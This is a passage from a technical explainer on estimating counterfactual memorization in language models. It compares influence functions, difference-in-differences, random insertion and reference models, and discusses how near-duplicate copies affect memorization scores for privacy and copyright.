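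The calculation needs only one model and a supply of random prefixes, with no control passages. Tiwari and colleagues used 5,000 prefixes for each estimate of P(s). For the largest LLaMA and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first condition failed the second. The share was highest for names four tokens long, which is consistent with OLMo 2's high success rate on short continuations it had never trained on. Even among 1,000 strings with 50-token continuations from Google's extraction challenge, about 40% failed.

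These percentages depend heavily on n. Tiwari and colleagues set n to the average ratio for a group of continuations they knew were easy to predict. A few very large ratios can raise this average, and a higher n makes more sequences fail. They note that this choice doesn't guarantee any particular false positive rate.

To validate the metric, they compared it with counterfactual scores for the 50 WikiText sequences they had removed one at a time, and found a correlation of 0.71. Some of this correlation is automatic because, on a logarithmic scale, both measures start from the probability that the trained model gives the continuation. The counterfactual score subtracts the probability given by a model trained without the sequence, and the prior-aware metric subtracts the average over random prefixes. If these three quantities were independent and had equal variance, the two measures would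 still have a correlation of 0.5.

The metric also wrongly counts text as memorized when the text is predictable only from its own opening. The numbers from 48,231 to 48,260 are almost certain to follow the numbers from 48,211 to 48,230, but have a probability of practically zero after a random passage. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore very large, so the list counts as memorized, as it does under the k-eidetic definition.

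## Estimating the missing model with little or no retraining

Both tests give the wrong result for the list of numbers because neither compares the model with one that never trained on it. Training hundreds of these OUT models is too expensive for a large language model, but there are cheaper ways to estimate how one would perform. Researchers can calculate its weights from the finished model, infer its performance from saved checkpoints, insert texts at random into one large training run, or train a single reference model and accept a noisier estimate.

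### Influence functions

An influence function uses calculus to estimate how a model's weights would differ if one example had been missing from training. Let θ be the weights of the finished model and N the number of training examples. Let g be the gradient of the loss on example x, which lists how fast that loss would change with each weight. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Lesci and colleagues give the standard formula:

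θ without x ≈ θ + (1/N) · H⁻¹ · g

At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Without x they no longer do, so the minimum moves. It moves further in directions where the loss is flat, and the inverse of H accounts for this.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and predicts θ for every input. The training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)². Training sets θ to the mean, 4. To estimate θ without the 10, we use g = 4 − 10 = −6 and H = 1, so the formula gives 4 − 6/4 = 2.5. Retraining would give the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2. The formula underestimates the change because H still includes the removed number's contribution to the curvature. Dividing the estimated change of −1.5 by 1 − ¼ corrects this, giving a change of −2 and a θ of exactly 2.

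The change in the weights also yields the change in the loss on x itself, which is the effect that a memorization score measures:

increase in the loss on x ≈ (1/N) · gᵀ · H⁻¹ · g

These approximations are accurate if the loss is strictly convex (shaped like a single bowl), if H is positive definite (the loss curves upward in every direction), and if training has reached the minimum. Lesci and colleagues point out that language models typically meet none of these conditions. A deep network's loss has many minima, so a model retrained without x might end up in a different one. The loss is almost flat in some directions, which makes the inverse of H very large. And developers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, H would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method replaces it with something much smaller.

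A widely used method called TRAK treats the network as linear near its final weights and uses a random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that both steps can cause substantial errors. Even for an example's effect on itself, their bound on the error from the linear step is of the same order as the effect. TRAK therefore doesn't preserve the exact ranking of examples by leave-one-out influence, although it does separate strong influences from weak ones. The main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, but the 1.6-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost calculation had about 48 parameters per document.

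Memorized text causes a further difficulty. If a model gives the true next token a probability of p, the gradient of the usual loss is

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p/(1 − p)]

When p is 0.99, the factor 1 − p makes the usual gradient a hundredth the size of the negative log-odds gradient. The better a model has memorized a token, the smaller the token's gradient, even if an OUT model would have had no chance of predicting it. Multiplying by the inverse of H may offset part of this shrinkage. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual gradient with the negative log-odds gradient in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*.

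Yu and colleagues tested the change by retraining. On a benchmark of factual questions, they removed the training documents that each method ranked as most influential and retrained with eight seeds. A larger drop in accuracy means that the method found more of the documents that mattered. With the usual gradient, the largest removal lowered accuracy by 8% for TRAK and 30% for EK-FAC, a method that approximates H layer by layer. With the log-odds gradient, the drop was 40% for TRAK, and it reached 46% for EK-FAC when they also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Changing the gradient therefore improved on TRAK's original result more than switching to EK-FAC did.

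Repeated information remained a problem for the standard versions. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. In one of their tasks, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when a single document stated each fact, but less than 10% when 50 differently worded documents did. For EK-FAC, the share fell from 70% to 45%.

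In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) ran a test closer to pretraining. They retrained a 50-million-parameter model on many subsets of a 10-billion-token pool and checked how well each method had predicted which subsets would give the best results on five benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.118 for TRAK, 0.174 for an older method called TracIn, and 0.361 for their own method, GRASP. The older methods add up a separate score for each example, so they score a second copy of a page as highly as the first, although the model has little left to learn from it. GRASP subtracts a penalty when the chosen examples resemble one another.

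Other checks are consistent with this. Li and colleagues' correlation of 0.40 against single removals is in a similar range. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on three practical tasks and found that none was best at all of them and that simpler baselines were competitive. Tests by full retraining are often very small. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports one on four test passages.

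Nearly all these tests measure the effect of training texts on other texts, so influence functions may be better at flagging strongly memorized texts than the correlations suggest. However, they are not accurate enough to replace a memorization score. They can also require a lot of computation, because computing a full gradient for every training text takes about as much as one epoch of training. For a model trained for only one epoch, this is about as much computation as training it again.

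### Difference-in-differences

Economists often estimate the effect of a policy by comparing the change in places that adopted it with the change in places that did not. Lesci and colleagues applied this method, called difference-in-differences, to training. Their "policy" is training on a particular batch of texts, and the comparison group is a validation set that the model never trains on. The estimate is

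memorization = [Y_c(batch) − Y_before(batch)] − [Y_c(validation) − Y_before(validation)]

Y is the average log-likelihood of the texts, where a text's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. "Before" is the last checkpoint before the model trains on the batch, and c is any later checkpoint. The table gives invented values in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

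| | Before training on the batch | At a later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | −5,000 | −4,880 | +120 |
| Validation texts | −5,060 | −4,960 | +100 |

The estimate is 120 − 100 = 20 nats. The method predicts that a model not trained on this batch would have reached −5,000 + 100 = −4,900 on it, and the real model did 20 nats better. Subtracting only the two values at the later checkpoint would give 80 nats, which is 60 too many because the batch was easier to predict all along.

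The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the model would have improved on it as much as on the validation texts. This is weaker than requiring the two groups to be alike, since one can be harder than the other as long as both improve at the same rate. The assumption could fail if copies elsewhere in the training data were more common for the validation texts than for the batch. The model would then improve faster on the validation texts, and the estimate of memorization would be too low.

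A further assumption, no anticipation, is that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. The order of events guarantees this during the first pass through the data, but not during a second pass, because the model has already trained on the batch by the time the "before" checkpoint is saved.

Lesci and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of eight open models from 2023 with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers had published the training data and a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. The researchers scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences at 96 checkpoints. At two operations per parameter per token, the scoring takes about 0.4% of the computation used to train a model, or about two days on one H100 for the largest Pythia.

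They called the full set of estimates, for every batch at every later checkpoint, a memorization profile. Memorization was strongest immediately after a model trained on a batch, and this first effect was larger early in training, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was high. Much of it then faded, and the rest levelled off after about 25,000 steps. By the end of the first pass, many batches no longer showed a statistically significant effect, and the most recent batches showed the largest. Larger models memorized more and kept it longer, while the smallest kept nothing measurable. The profile of a 410-million-parameter model largely predicted that of the 12-billion-parameter model.

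These estimates are averages over very large groups. A Pythia model trains on about a million sequences between two checkpoints, and the researchers sampled 100 of them. Suppose that the model perfectly memorizes one sequence in 1,000, raising that sequence's log-likelihood by 5,000 nats, and memorizes none of the rest. The average effect is then 5 nats, and a sample of 100 would contain no memorized sequences about 90% of the time. A statistically insignificant estimate for a batch therefore doesn't show that the model has forgotten every text in it.

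### One model or a training procedure

Subset scores, like Feldman's score, measure a training algorithm's tendency to memorize, which Lesci and colleagues call architectural memorization. Difference-in-differences uses checkpoints from a single training run and measures memorization only in the model that run produced.

The distinction matters because of effects like that of data order in Pythia. Suppose that training on a text raises its final log-likelihood by 10 nats if the text appears in the last tenth of the run and by 1 nat otherwise. Over random orders, the average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 nats. A developer choosing between training procedures needs this average, because nobody yet knows when the text will appear. But in the released model, the effect is either 10 nats or 1.

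Someone with a complaint about a released model would want to know which texts that model memorized. Difference-in-differences studies a single model but averages over texts. It can show that the model memorized the last batches more strongly, but not how strongly it memorized a particular text. Subset methods score individual texts, but they average each score over many models. Measuring how strongly one model memorized one text would require knowing how the same training run would have turned out without that text, which Lesci and colleagues consider too hard to estimate because texts differ so much.

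### Texts inserted at random

Researchers who control the training run can collect a pool of texts, randomly choose which to include in the training data, and compare the finished model's performance on the included and excluded texts. Performance on the excluded texts stands in for the missing model's performance on the included ones. Because the choice is random, the two groups of texts differ only by chance, whereas the Wikipedia passages in the conformal test also differed in date.

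In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight main models this way, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters), training data (100 or 500 billion tokens) and whether texts were inserted. The inserted texts included book passages, biographies, chats and exam questions. For most types of text, the researchers randomly assigned each one to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 documents that matched the texts. In total, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger.

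The table is for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. It gives the probability that a random inserted text has a lower loss than a random text left out, so 0.5 means the two groups are indistinguishable by loss.

| Copies inserted | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
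| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The top row is the closest to a leave-one-out comparison, and the effect there is barely visible. Still, in the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question raised average accuracy on three of the inserted benchmarks.

With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues also trained six more models with 1 billion parameters, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of the run. The model given the texts in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while the model given them in the last quarter memorized more than if they had been spread throughout. This controlled experiment supports the Pythia result.

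The models without insertions could also serve as a baseline, but unlike an OUT model, they have not learned the format that hundreds of inserted biographies share. The texts left out of the same run are therefore the better basis for estimating counterfactual memorization.

The design assumes that each inserted text hardly affects the results for the others, beyond teaching the model a shared format. Wei and colleagues checked this by training three models, each with only one category of insertion (copyright, privacy or test questions). The results matched those of the model with all three. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) stated the assumption formally in *Train Once, Answer All*. The experiments are independent if the outcome Yᵢ of each experiment i has the same probability distribution regardless of which other experiments take place in the same run.

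Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run, retraining the open model OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens and changing 1.8% of them. Including test questions four times in the training data raised the model's accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and including them 144 times raised it by 19 points. Increasing the number of copies of a canary made of rare tokens from one to 16 doubled the measured privacy risk. The experiments hardly affected the model otherwise; it scored 55.15% on 10,000 other questions, compared with 55.51% for the original.

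To look for interactions between the experiments, they took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on one experiment's data at a time, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant effects. The same test did detect a known connection between two science exams, since training on the answers to one raised accuracy on the other by 6.2 points. But the test was unsuitable for the verbatim memorization experiment, one of the ten, and brief training could miss interactions that develop slowly.

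Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, an older type than the H100. Most of that computing went to training models specially for research. Planting texts in a training run that a developer already plans adds almost no computing. However, the results are averages for groups of planted texts, and nobody can plant texts in a model that has finished training.

### A single reference model

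For fine-tuning, researchers can usually afford at least one OUT model. *TRAP* divides a dataset at random into two halves and trains a model on each half with the same settings. Each model then serves as the reference for the other, so the pair gives a score for every record in the dataset:

score = log p(text | model trained on it) − log p(text | reference model)

The calculation averages this difference over the tokens of interest, such as the digits of a phone number. For any record, one half of the data is a random subset that includes it and the other is a random subset that doesn't, so the expected score equals the counterfactual score for subsets of half the data. The two short runs together take about as much compute as one run on the full dataset.

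The estimate is unbiased only in that its errors average out over many random splits. If a model's average log-probability for a phone number varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score from one pair of models has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Like other subset scores, this score also tends to be higher than one for the full dataset.

Averages over many records are less noisy, and *TRAP* uses them to study what increases memorization. In one experiment, 20 of the 2,000 training examples had a random four-digit number as the answer, which the model could only memorize. With training stopped at the lowest validation loss, the model memorized these numbers much more strongly than when it trained on those 20 examples alone. The other 1,980 examples kept the validation loss falling for several more epochs, and the model trained on the numbers again in each one.

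Morris and colleagues measure a similar difference in bits. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, because a text with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁵ takes about 45 bits to encode. They define unintended memorization as the number of bits that the trained model saves when the reference model is already available. In practice they estimate it as

memorization = log₂ max(p_trained, p_reference) − log₂ p_reference

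If the reference gives a text a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁴⁵, the trained model has memorized 15 bits. If the trained model gives it only 2⁻⁷⁰, the memorization score is zero, because the reference provides the shorter code. A training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰ would also score close to zero, because both models should be able to calculate it.

Because this estimate can't be negative, its errors don't cancel as they do in *TRAP*. If the two models differ on unmemorized texts only by random noise with a standard deviation of 5 bits, the average score is about 2 bits instead of zero.

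The choice of reference matters even more. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used as the reference either a model of the same size trained on their entire dataset or whichever model predicted the evaluation text best, even if it was larger. A reference trained on the entire dataset has also trained on the text being scored, and anything it memorized lowers the score. A larger reference can predict text better for reasons unrelated to memorization. With the best-predicting model as the reference, measured memorization rose and then fell as the training sets grew, partly because the smaller models had begun to predict the text worse than the reference.

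This problem disappears with random strings of tokens, because their exact probabilities are known and can serve as the reference. Morris and colleagues found that models with up to 20 million parameters could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds for larger models, a model with 1.6 billion parameters can store about 5.8 billion bits. That is about 170 bits per document when spread over 33.6 million documents, and a random ten-digit number alone takes 33 bits. Memorizing some documents word for word must therefore leave less room for the rest.

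### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | Stand-in for the missing model | What it measures | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Calculated weights | One text in one model, roughly | No retraining, but up to one epoch's computation to score every text | The loss is convex and training has converged |
| Difference-in-differences | The batch's earlier performance plus the improvement on validation texts | The average for a batch in one model | About 0.4% of the training computation for Pythia | Parallel trends |
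| Random insertion | Inserted texts' counterparts that the random draw left out | The average for texts with the same number of copies in one model | Almost nothing if the run is going ahead anyway | Inserted texts barely affect one another's results |
| Reference model | One other trained model | One text, with a lot of noise | Two half-size runs, or none if a suitable model exists | The reference differs only in not having trained on the text |

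The choice of method is often determined by what a researcher can access. Random insertion requires control of the training run, and difference-in-differences requires checkpoints and a record of which texts the model trained on between them. Influence functions require the weights and the texts in question, plus enough training data to estimate H. An outsider who can obtain only a finished model's probabilities can use only the reference model method, and will rarely find a reference model trained on the same data except for the text in question.

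## Near-duplicates and the disagreement between measures

Even with a perfect estimate of the model trained without a given example, the measures would still disagree about text that occurs many times. GPT-2 could reproduce the MIT software license in full, for example, but the leave-one-out score for the copy on any one web page is almost certainly close to zero, because removing that page leaves thousands of other copies.

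### How copies change the scores

A model trained on j copies of a text completes it with some probability s(j). With six copies in the dataset, an extraction test measures s(6), while each copy's leave-one-out score is s(6) − s(5). If one copy is enough for a model to learn the text, s(6) and s(5) are both 1 and every copy scores zero.

Training on random subsets weakens this effect. If there are c other copies and each is in a subset with probability r, the chance that an OUT model has trained on at least one of them is

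1 − (1 − r)^c

With c = 5 other copies and r = 0.25, the fraction of the data that Zhang and colleagues used to train each model, about 76% of a copy's OUT models have trained on at least one of the other copies. Those models can complete the text anyway, so the copy's subset score is 0.24. A unique text that a model learns just as easily would score 1.

The result also depends on how many copies a model must train on before it can complete the text. The table is for six identical copies and r = 0.25, and is calculated on the assumption that a model always completes the text once it has trained on that many copies and never does before.

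| Copies needed | Score if the text had only one copy | Exact score of each of the six copies | Subset score of each of the six copies | Effect of removing all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

Copies don't always lower the score. In the second row they raise the subset score from 0 to 0.40, and in the third row every copy is necessary, so each has an exact score of 1. The first row is the best guide to text with far more copies than a model needs, such as the license. It also fits the correlation of −0.39 that Zhang and colleagues found between scores and numbers of near-duplicates, since their models trained for 60 epochs and could learn a good deal from one copy. The other rows may be closer to a large model that trains on its data once. In the Hubble models of Wei and colleagues, one copy of a text had hardly any effect,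 while 64 copies had a very clear effect.

### Fine-tuning with and without near-duplicates

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect of near-duplicates on GPT-Neo 1.3B. They took 1,100 question-and-answer records from a public dataset and made four near-duplicates of each of 100 of them, each time replacing one token of the answer with a random token. They then fine-tuned 1,000 models, giving each of the resulting 1,500 records a one-half probability of being in a model's training data. By the formula above, about 94% of the OUT models for a record with near-duplicates had trained on at least one of its other four versions.

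| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (how much training on the record lowers its loss) | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU (overlap between the model's answer and the true one, from 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by the second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Self-influence and extraction rank the two groups in opposite orders. The higher BLEU is expected, because a model trained on all five versions has had five times as much exposure to the text. But self-influence fell to about a third at the same time, which matters for the choice of measure.

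A BLEU of 0.363 is still well short of exact extraction. When Meeus and colleagues asked a model where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, its answer had a BLEU of 0.50. It reproduced most of the training answer word for word, but credited the name to a different man in the 1960s rather than to the fish wholesaler who invented it in 1977.

They propose looking at the influence of every training record on the target, not only the target's influence on itself. A unique record has one influence far above the rest, while a record with four near-duplicates has five of similar size. If the other four are all close to the second largest, the five sum to roughly 2, more than the 1.41 of a unique record. The ratio in the last row of the table summarizes this pattern and can be computed without further training.

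The ratio also helps find near-duplicates that nobody added on purpose. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers on subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and looked for low ratios among pictures with above-median self-influence. The picture with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it. A low ratio is therefore a useful warning that a self-influence score may be misleading, although it doesn't measure how strongly a model has memorized the shared content. For the two million documents of Zhang and colleagues, the full set of pairwise influences would contain over four trillion values.

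### What one copy adds when others remain

In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), Yiyong Liu, Jiayang Liu and colleagues separated the effect of a text from that of its near-duplicates, which they call its family. They trained models under four conditions: with neither the text nor its family, with only the text, with only the family, and with both. The table shows how well the models' scores on the texts distinguish pairs of these conditions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

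| Dataset and task | Text alone or neither | Family alone or neither | Both or family alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classifying pictures | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| CC-News, predicting the next token | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| AG-News, classifying articles | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| AG-News, predicting the next token | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The last column corresponds to leave-one-out for a text that has near-duplicates. In classifiers, the text adds almost nothing to the effect of the rest of its family, as expected from the argument about copies, but in language models it still has a measurable effect.

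The two AG-News rows use the same network and the same articles, so the difference between them comes from the task. A classifier only has to learn the label, which it can learn from any member of the family. For a language model, each exposure to an exact sequence can lower the loss a little further. The 1.00 in the last row is less surprising given that the families in that experiment were paraphrases with almost none of the article's wording. The 0.75 for CC-News is better evidence because those families were real copies and edited versions of news stories.

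When a text has many copies in the training data, its leave-one-out score can be close to zero if the score is based on completions and clearly above zero if it is based on loss. Removing one copy may slightly lower the probability of each token, but greedy decoding still produces the whole text as long as the true tokens remain the most probable.

### Deleting what a model can complete

Liu and colleagues gave their 1.6-billion-parameter model the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected the 151,598 cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every copy of these 50-token sequences, rather than just one, trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data and repeated the test. They did the same for models of three other sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

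In further runs, they also deleted any 50-token stretch of training text that shared 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with one of the sequences.

| What they deleted | Training tokens kept | Still completed, 1.6 billion parameters | Still completed, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 99.95% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| Stretches sharing 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Stretches sharing 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
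| Stretches sharing 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The strictest filter discards nearly a third of the data, much of it unrelated to the deleted sequences, so some of the last drop might occur because the model is weaker overall. That explanation hardly applies to the 10-token filter, which removes less than 2% of the data and already brings the rate below 3%.

Most of the sequences left after exact deletion had near-duplicates that the filter missed. One came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which many pages quote, some with slight differences such as "where in" as two words or a lowercase "s" in "State". Others came from templates, such as genealogy pages that differ only in the surname. With the strictest filter, the remaining sequences were mostly patterns, including the alphabet, consecutive dates and the ten times table. Liu and colleagues searched the training data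 for texts similar to a few randomly chosen sequences and found near-duplicates for each one. They found no case of a model inventing a long passage that neither similar text nor an obvious pattern could explain.

In a related test, the OLMo model of Bordt and Pawelczyk completed 74.4% of sequences it had never trained on verbatim. The 40% is a share of sequences that an earlier model had already completed, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

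Whether these are completions of text outside the training data depends on what counts as the same text. If only exact copies count, the Sixth Amendment passage was no longer in the data and the model completed it anyway. If small differences don't matter, the passage was still there and the model had memorized it. Cooper and colleagues make this choice explicit by fixing a length, a measure of distance d and a tolerance ε. A sequence s then counts as training text if

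d(y, s) ≤ ε for some sequence y of the same length in the training data

A tolerance of zero requires an exact copy. With a tolerance of a few tokens, the slightly different quotations of the Sixth Amendment count too. This explains most of the 40%, because the retrained models had still trained on the content. Distinguishing memorization from ordinary prediction still requires a matched comparison or an OUT model for patterns such as the ten times table.

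### Three definitions applied to the same training run

Ghosh and colleagues compared three definitions of memorization. Under recollection-based memorization, their name for measures that use only the trained model, a string is memorized if the model's loss on it falls below a fixed threshold. Under counterfactual memorization, the loss must fall below the OUT model's loss at the same epoch, and under contextual memorization, it must fall below the OUT model's lowest loss at any epoch.

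The invented losses below show how the verdicts can differ, with a recollection threshold of 0.2.

| Text | Loss after training on it | OUT loss at the same epoch | Lowest OUT loss | Recollection | Counterfactual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random account number | 0.05 | 6.0 | 5.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ten times table | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | yes | no | no |
| Partly learned recipe | 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | no | yes | yes |
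| Ordinary sentence, after overtraining | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | no | yes | no |

To test real models, Ghosh and colleagues invented languages whose strings come from grammar rules with known probabilities. They fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B and followed three strings that occurred with different frequencies. By the recollection measure, the model memorized the most frequent string first, at epoch 6, and the other two at epochs 10 and 12. The other two measures gave the reverse order. The order did not reverse in every experiment, but the measures also disagreed on larger samples. Recollection showed much more memorization among the most frequent tenth of strings than among the least frequent tenth, while the other measures showed about the same amount in both.

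This disagreement has a different cause from the one Meeus and colleagues found. Ghosh and colleagues trained the OUT model for each of the three strings without any copy of that string. The frequent string was still easy to predict because it used common grammar rules that the model could learn from other strings. Copied text can therefore have a low score because copies remain, because other text makes it predictable, or both, and removing every copy eliminates only the first cause.

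The fixed threshold caused another disagreement between the measures. In a language with little regularity, no strings counted as memorized under the recollection measure at the epoch with the best test loss, but nearly all did under the comparisons with OUT models. In a more regular language, nearly all the strings counted as memorized under recollection and a smaller share did under the other measures. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a single threshold doesn't work across languages. That is a good argument against comparing recollection rates for different kinds of text, but recollection can still be useful for judging whether a model will reproduce a particular string.

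### What a low score means for privacy and copyright

The low scores for copied text are arguably what a causal definition should give, because the score measures the effect of one example, and one more copy of the license has almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues wanted their measure to leave out common text for this reason. A near-zero score also correctly predicts that deleting one page will not stop a model from reproducing the page's content, which is useful to know before paying for retraining.

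Meeus and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that self-influence can seriously underestimate the risk when near-duplicates exist. If six web pages list a private phone number and a model outputs it, the number is exposed even if every page scores zero. Similarly, if a hundred pirate sites host a novel, a developer could truthfully report that no single site made a difference, although the model could not reproduce the text without any of them.

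Both readings are arithmetically correct, but one concerns removing a single copy and the other concerns removing every copy. A complaint about privacy or copyright usually requires a comparison with a model that never trained on the content at all, so a low score for one copy is not a defense.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that recollection measures exaggerate privacy risks. They tested OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different dataset from Pythia, on 10,000 strings that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had reportedly memorized. OLMo-1B predicted 52% of the strings with at least 90% accuracy, and it equalled or beat Pythia on 39%. They infer that such strings are predictable from context. They also report that the examples they inspected were mostly patterns and widely copied text, without sensitive personal details.

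The second point is stronger than the first. Their examples include a passage from the Bible and a 64-character checksum from common web code, and OLMo-1B completed both perfectly. No language model could work out the checksum from the surrounding code, so OLMo-1B must have trained on a copy of it. A reference model trained on a different dataset can therefore still have seen copies of the text that a fair comparison should exclude. Its success shows that the text is widely available, which may well reduce the privacy risk, but not that a model could predict the text without training on it.

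### Removing the whole group

The obvious repair is to remove all the copies together. If G is the set of training examples that contain some version of the text, the group score is

Pr[h completes the text | h ∼ A(S)] − Pr[h completes the text | h ∼ A(S∖G)]

With six copies this is s(6) − s(0), which equals the sum of the changes from removing the copies one after another:

[s(6) − s(5)] + [s(5) − s(4)] + … + [s(1) − s(0)]

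Ordinary leave-one-out measures only the first bracket. The subset method needs an equally small change, which is to include or exclude each whole group at random instead of each copy separately. Neither version requires more training runs than before, and exact scores require fewer because there are fewer groups than examples, though finding the groups takes extra work.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) gives an example of how much such a removal can reduce memorization. It follows models through successive rounds of fine-tuning and identifies 177 cases in which training on overlapping text led a model to memorize an email address. The data contained no exact duplicates of these addresses, but other passages shared the names in them. After the researchers removed those passages and repeated the round of training, the models memorized only 10 of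 the addresses. A group made up only of exact copies would not have included those passages.

### Where a group ends

Any rule for forming groups must separate copies from text that is merely related. A common rule for news articles scores each pair by dividing the number of five-token sequences they share by the number that occur in either article. Yiyong Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates using a cut-off score of 0.8, retrained their models, and tested articles that were not in the training data but resembled articles in it, with scores below the cut-off. A standard test that should wrongly identify 5% of absent articles as training data did so for about 92% of those with scores of 0.5 to 0.7 and about 99% of those with scores of 0.7 to 0.8.

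Paraphrases, which share meaning but not wording, mattered much less in that setting. When Yiyong Liu and colleagues used them in place of the near-duplicates, the rate of false identifications fell to 10%. But paraphrases had a clear effect in the AG-News experiment, where the models trained for several epochs. The right cut-off may therefore depend on the training procedure.

Someone who wants to hide copies can completely evade rules based on shared runs. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens and created up to 2,000 altered versions of each, for example by replacing half the tokens at random or by switching letters between capitals and lower case. Even a half-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on such versions could complete one of the original texts word for word, although no altered version needed to contain a long run from the original.

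Making groups larger creates the opposite problem. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that added documents to a late stage of OLMo 2's training and compared the result with the developer's own run, which had the same seed and data order. For each scientific paper added from arXiv, the experiment left out a similar one. The model's predictions improved by 0.0232 nats per token more on the added papers than on those left out. But predictions of the left-out papers also improved, by 0.0421 nats per token, mostly, it seems, because the model had trained on the other added documents. If all the papers were treated as one group, the measured effect would be nearly three times that of a single paper, and most of it would be general learning about scientific writing.

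The definition is Feldman's if each example is its own group, but if the whole dataset is one group, everything the model has learned counts as memorization. Grouping by similarity alone can make groups grow towards the whole dataset, because each page in a chain may closely resemble the next while the first and last have little in common.

Liu and colleagues suggest treating a collection of similar sequences as one unit of data, but which similarities should count depends on the purpose of the test. Someone worried about a surname in the genealogy pages would remove every page that mentions it, leaving the template in the data on the other pages. The website's owner, asking whether the model had copied the template, would remove all the pages. If the model had memorized the template thoroughly and the surname hardly at all, the same page would score low in the first test and high in the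 second.
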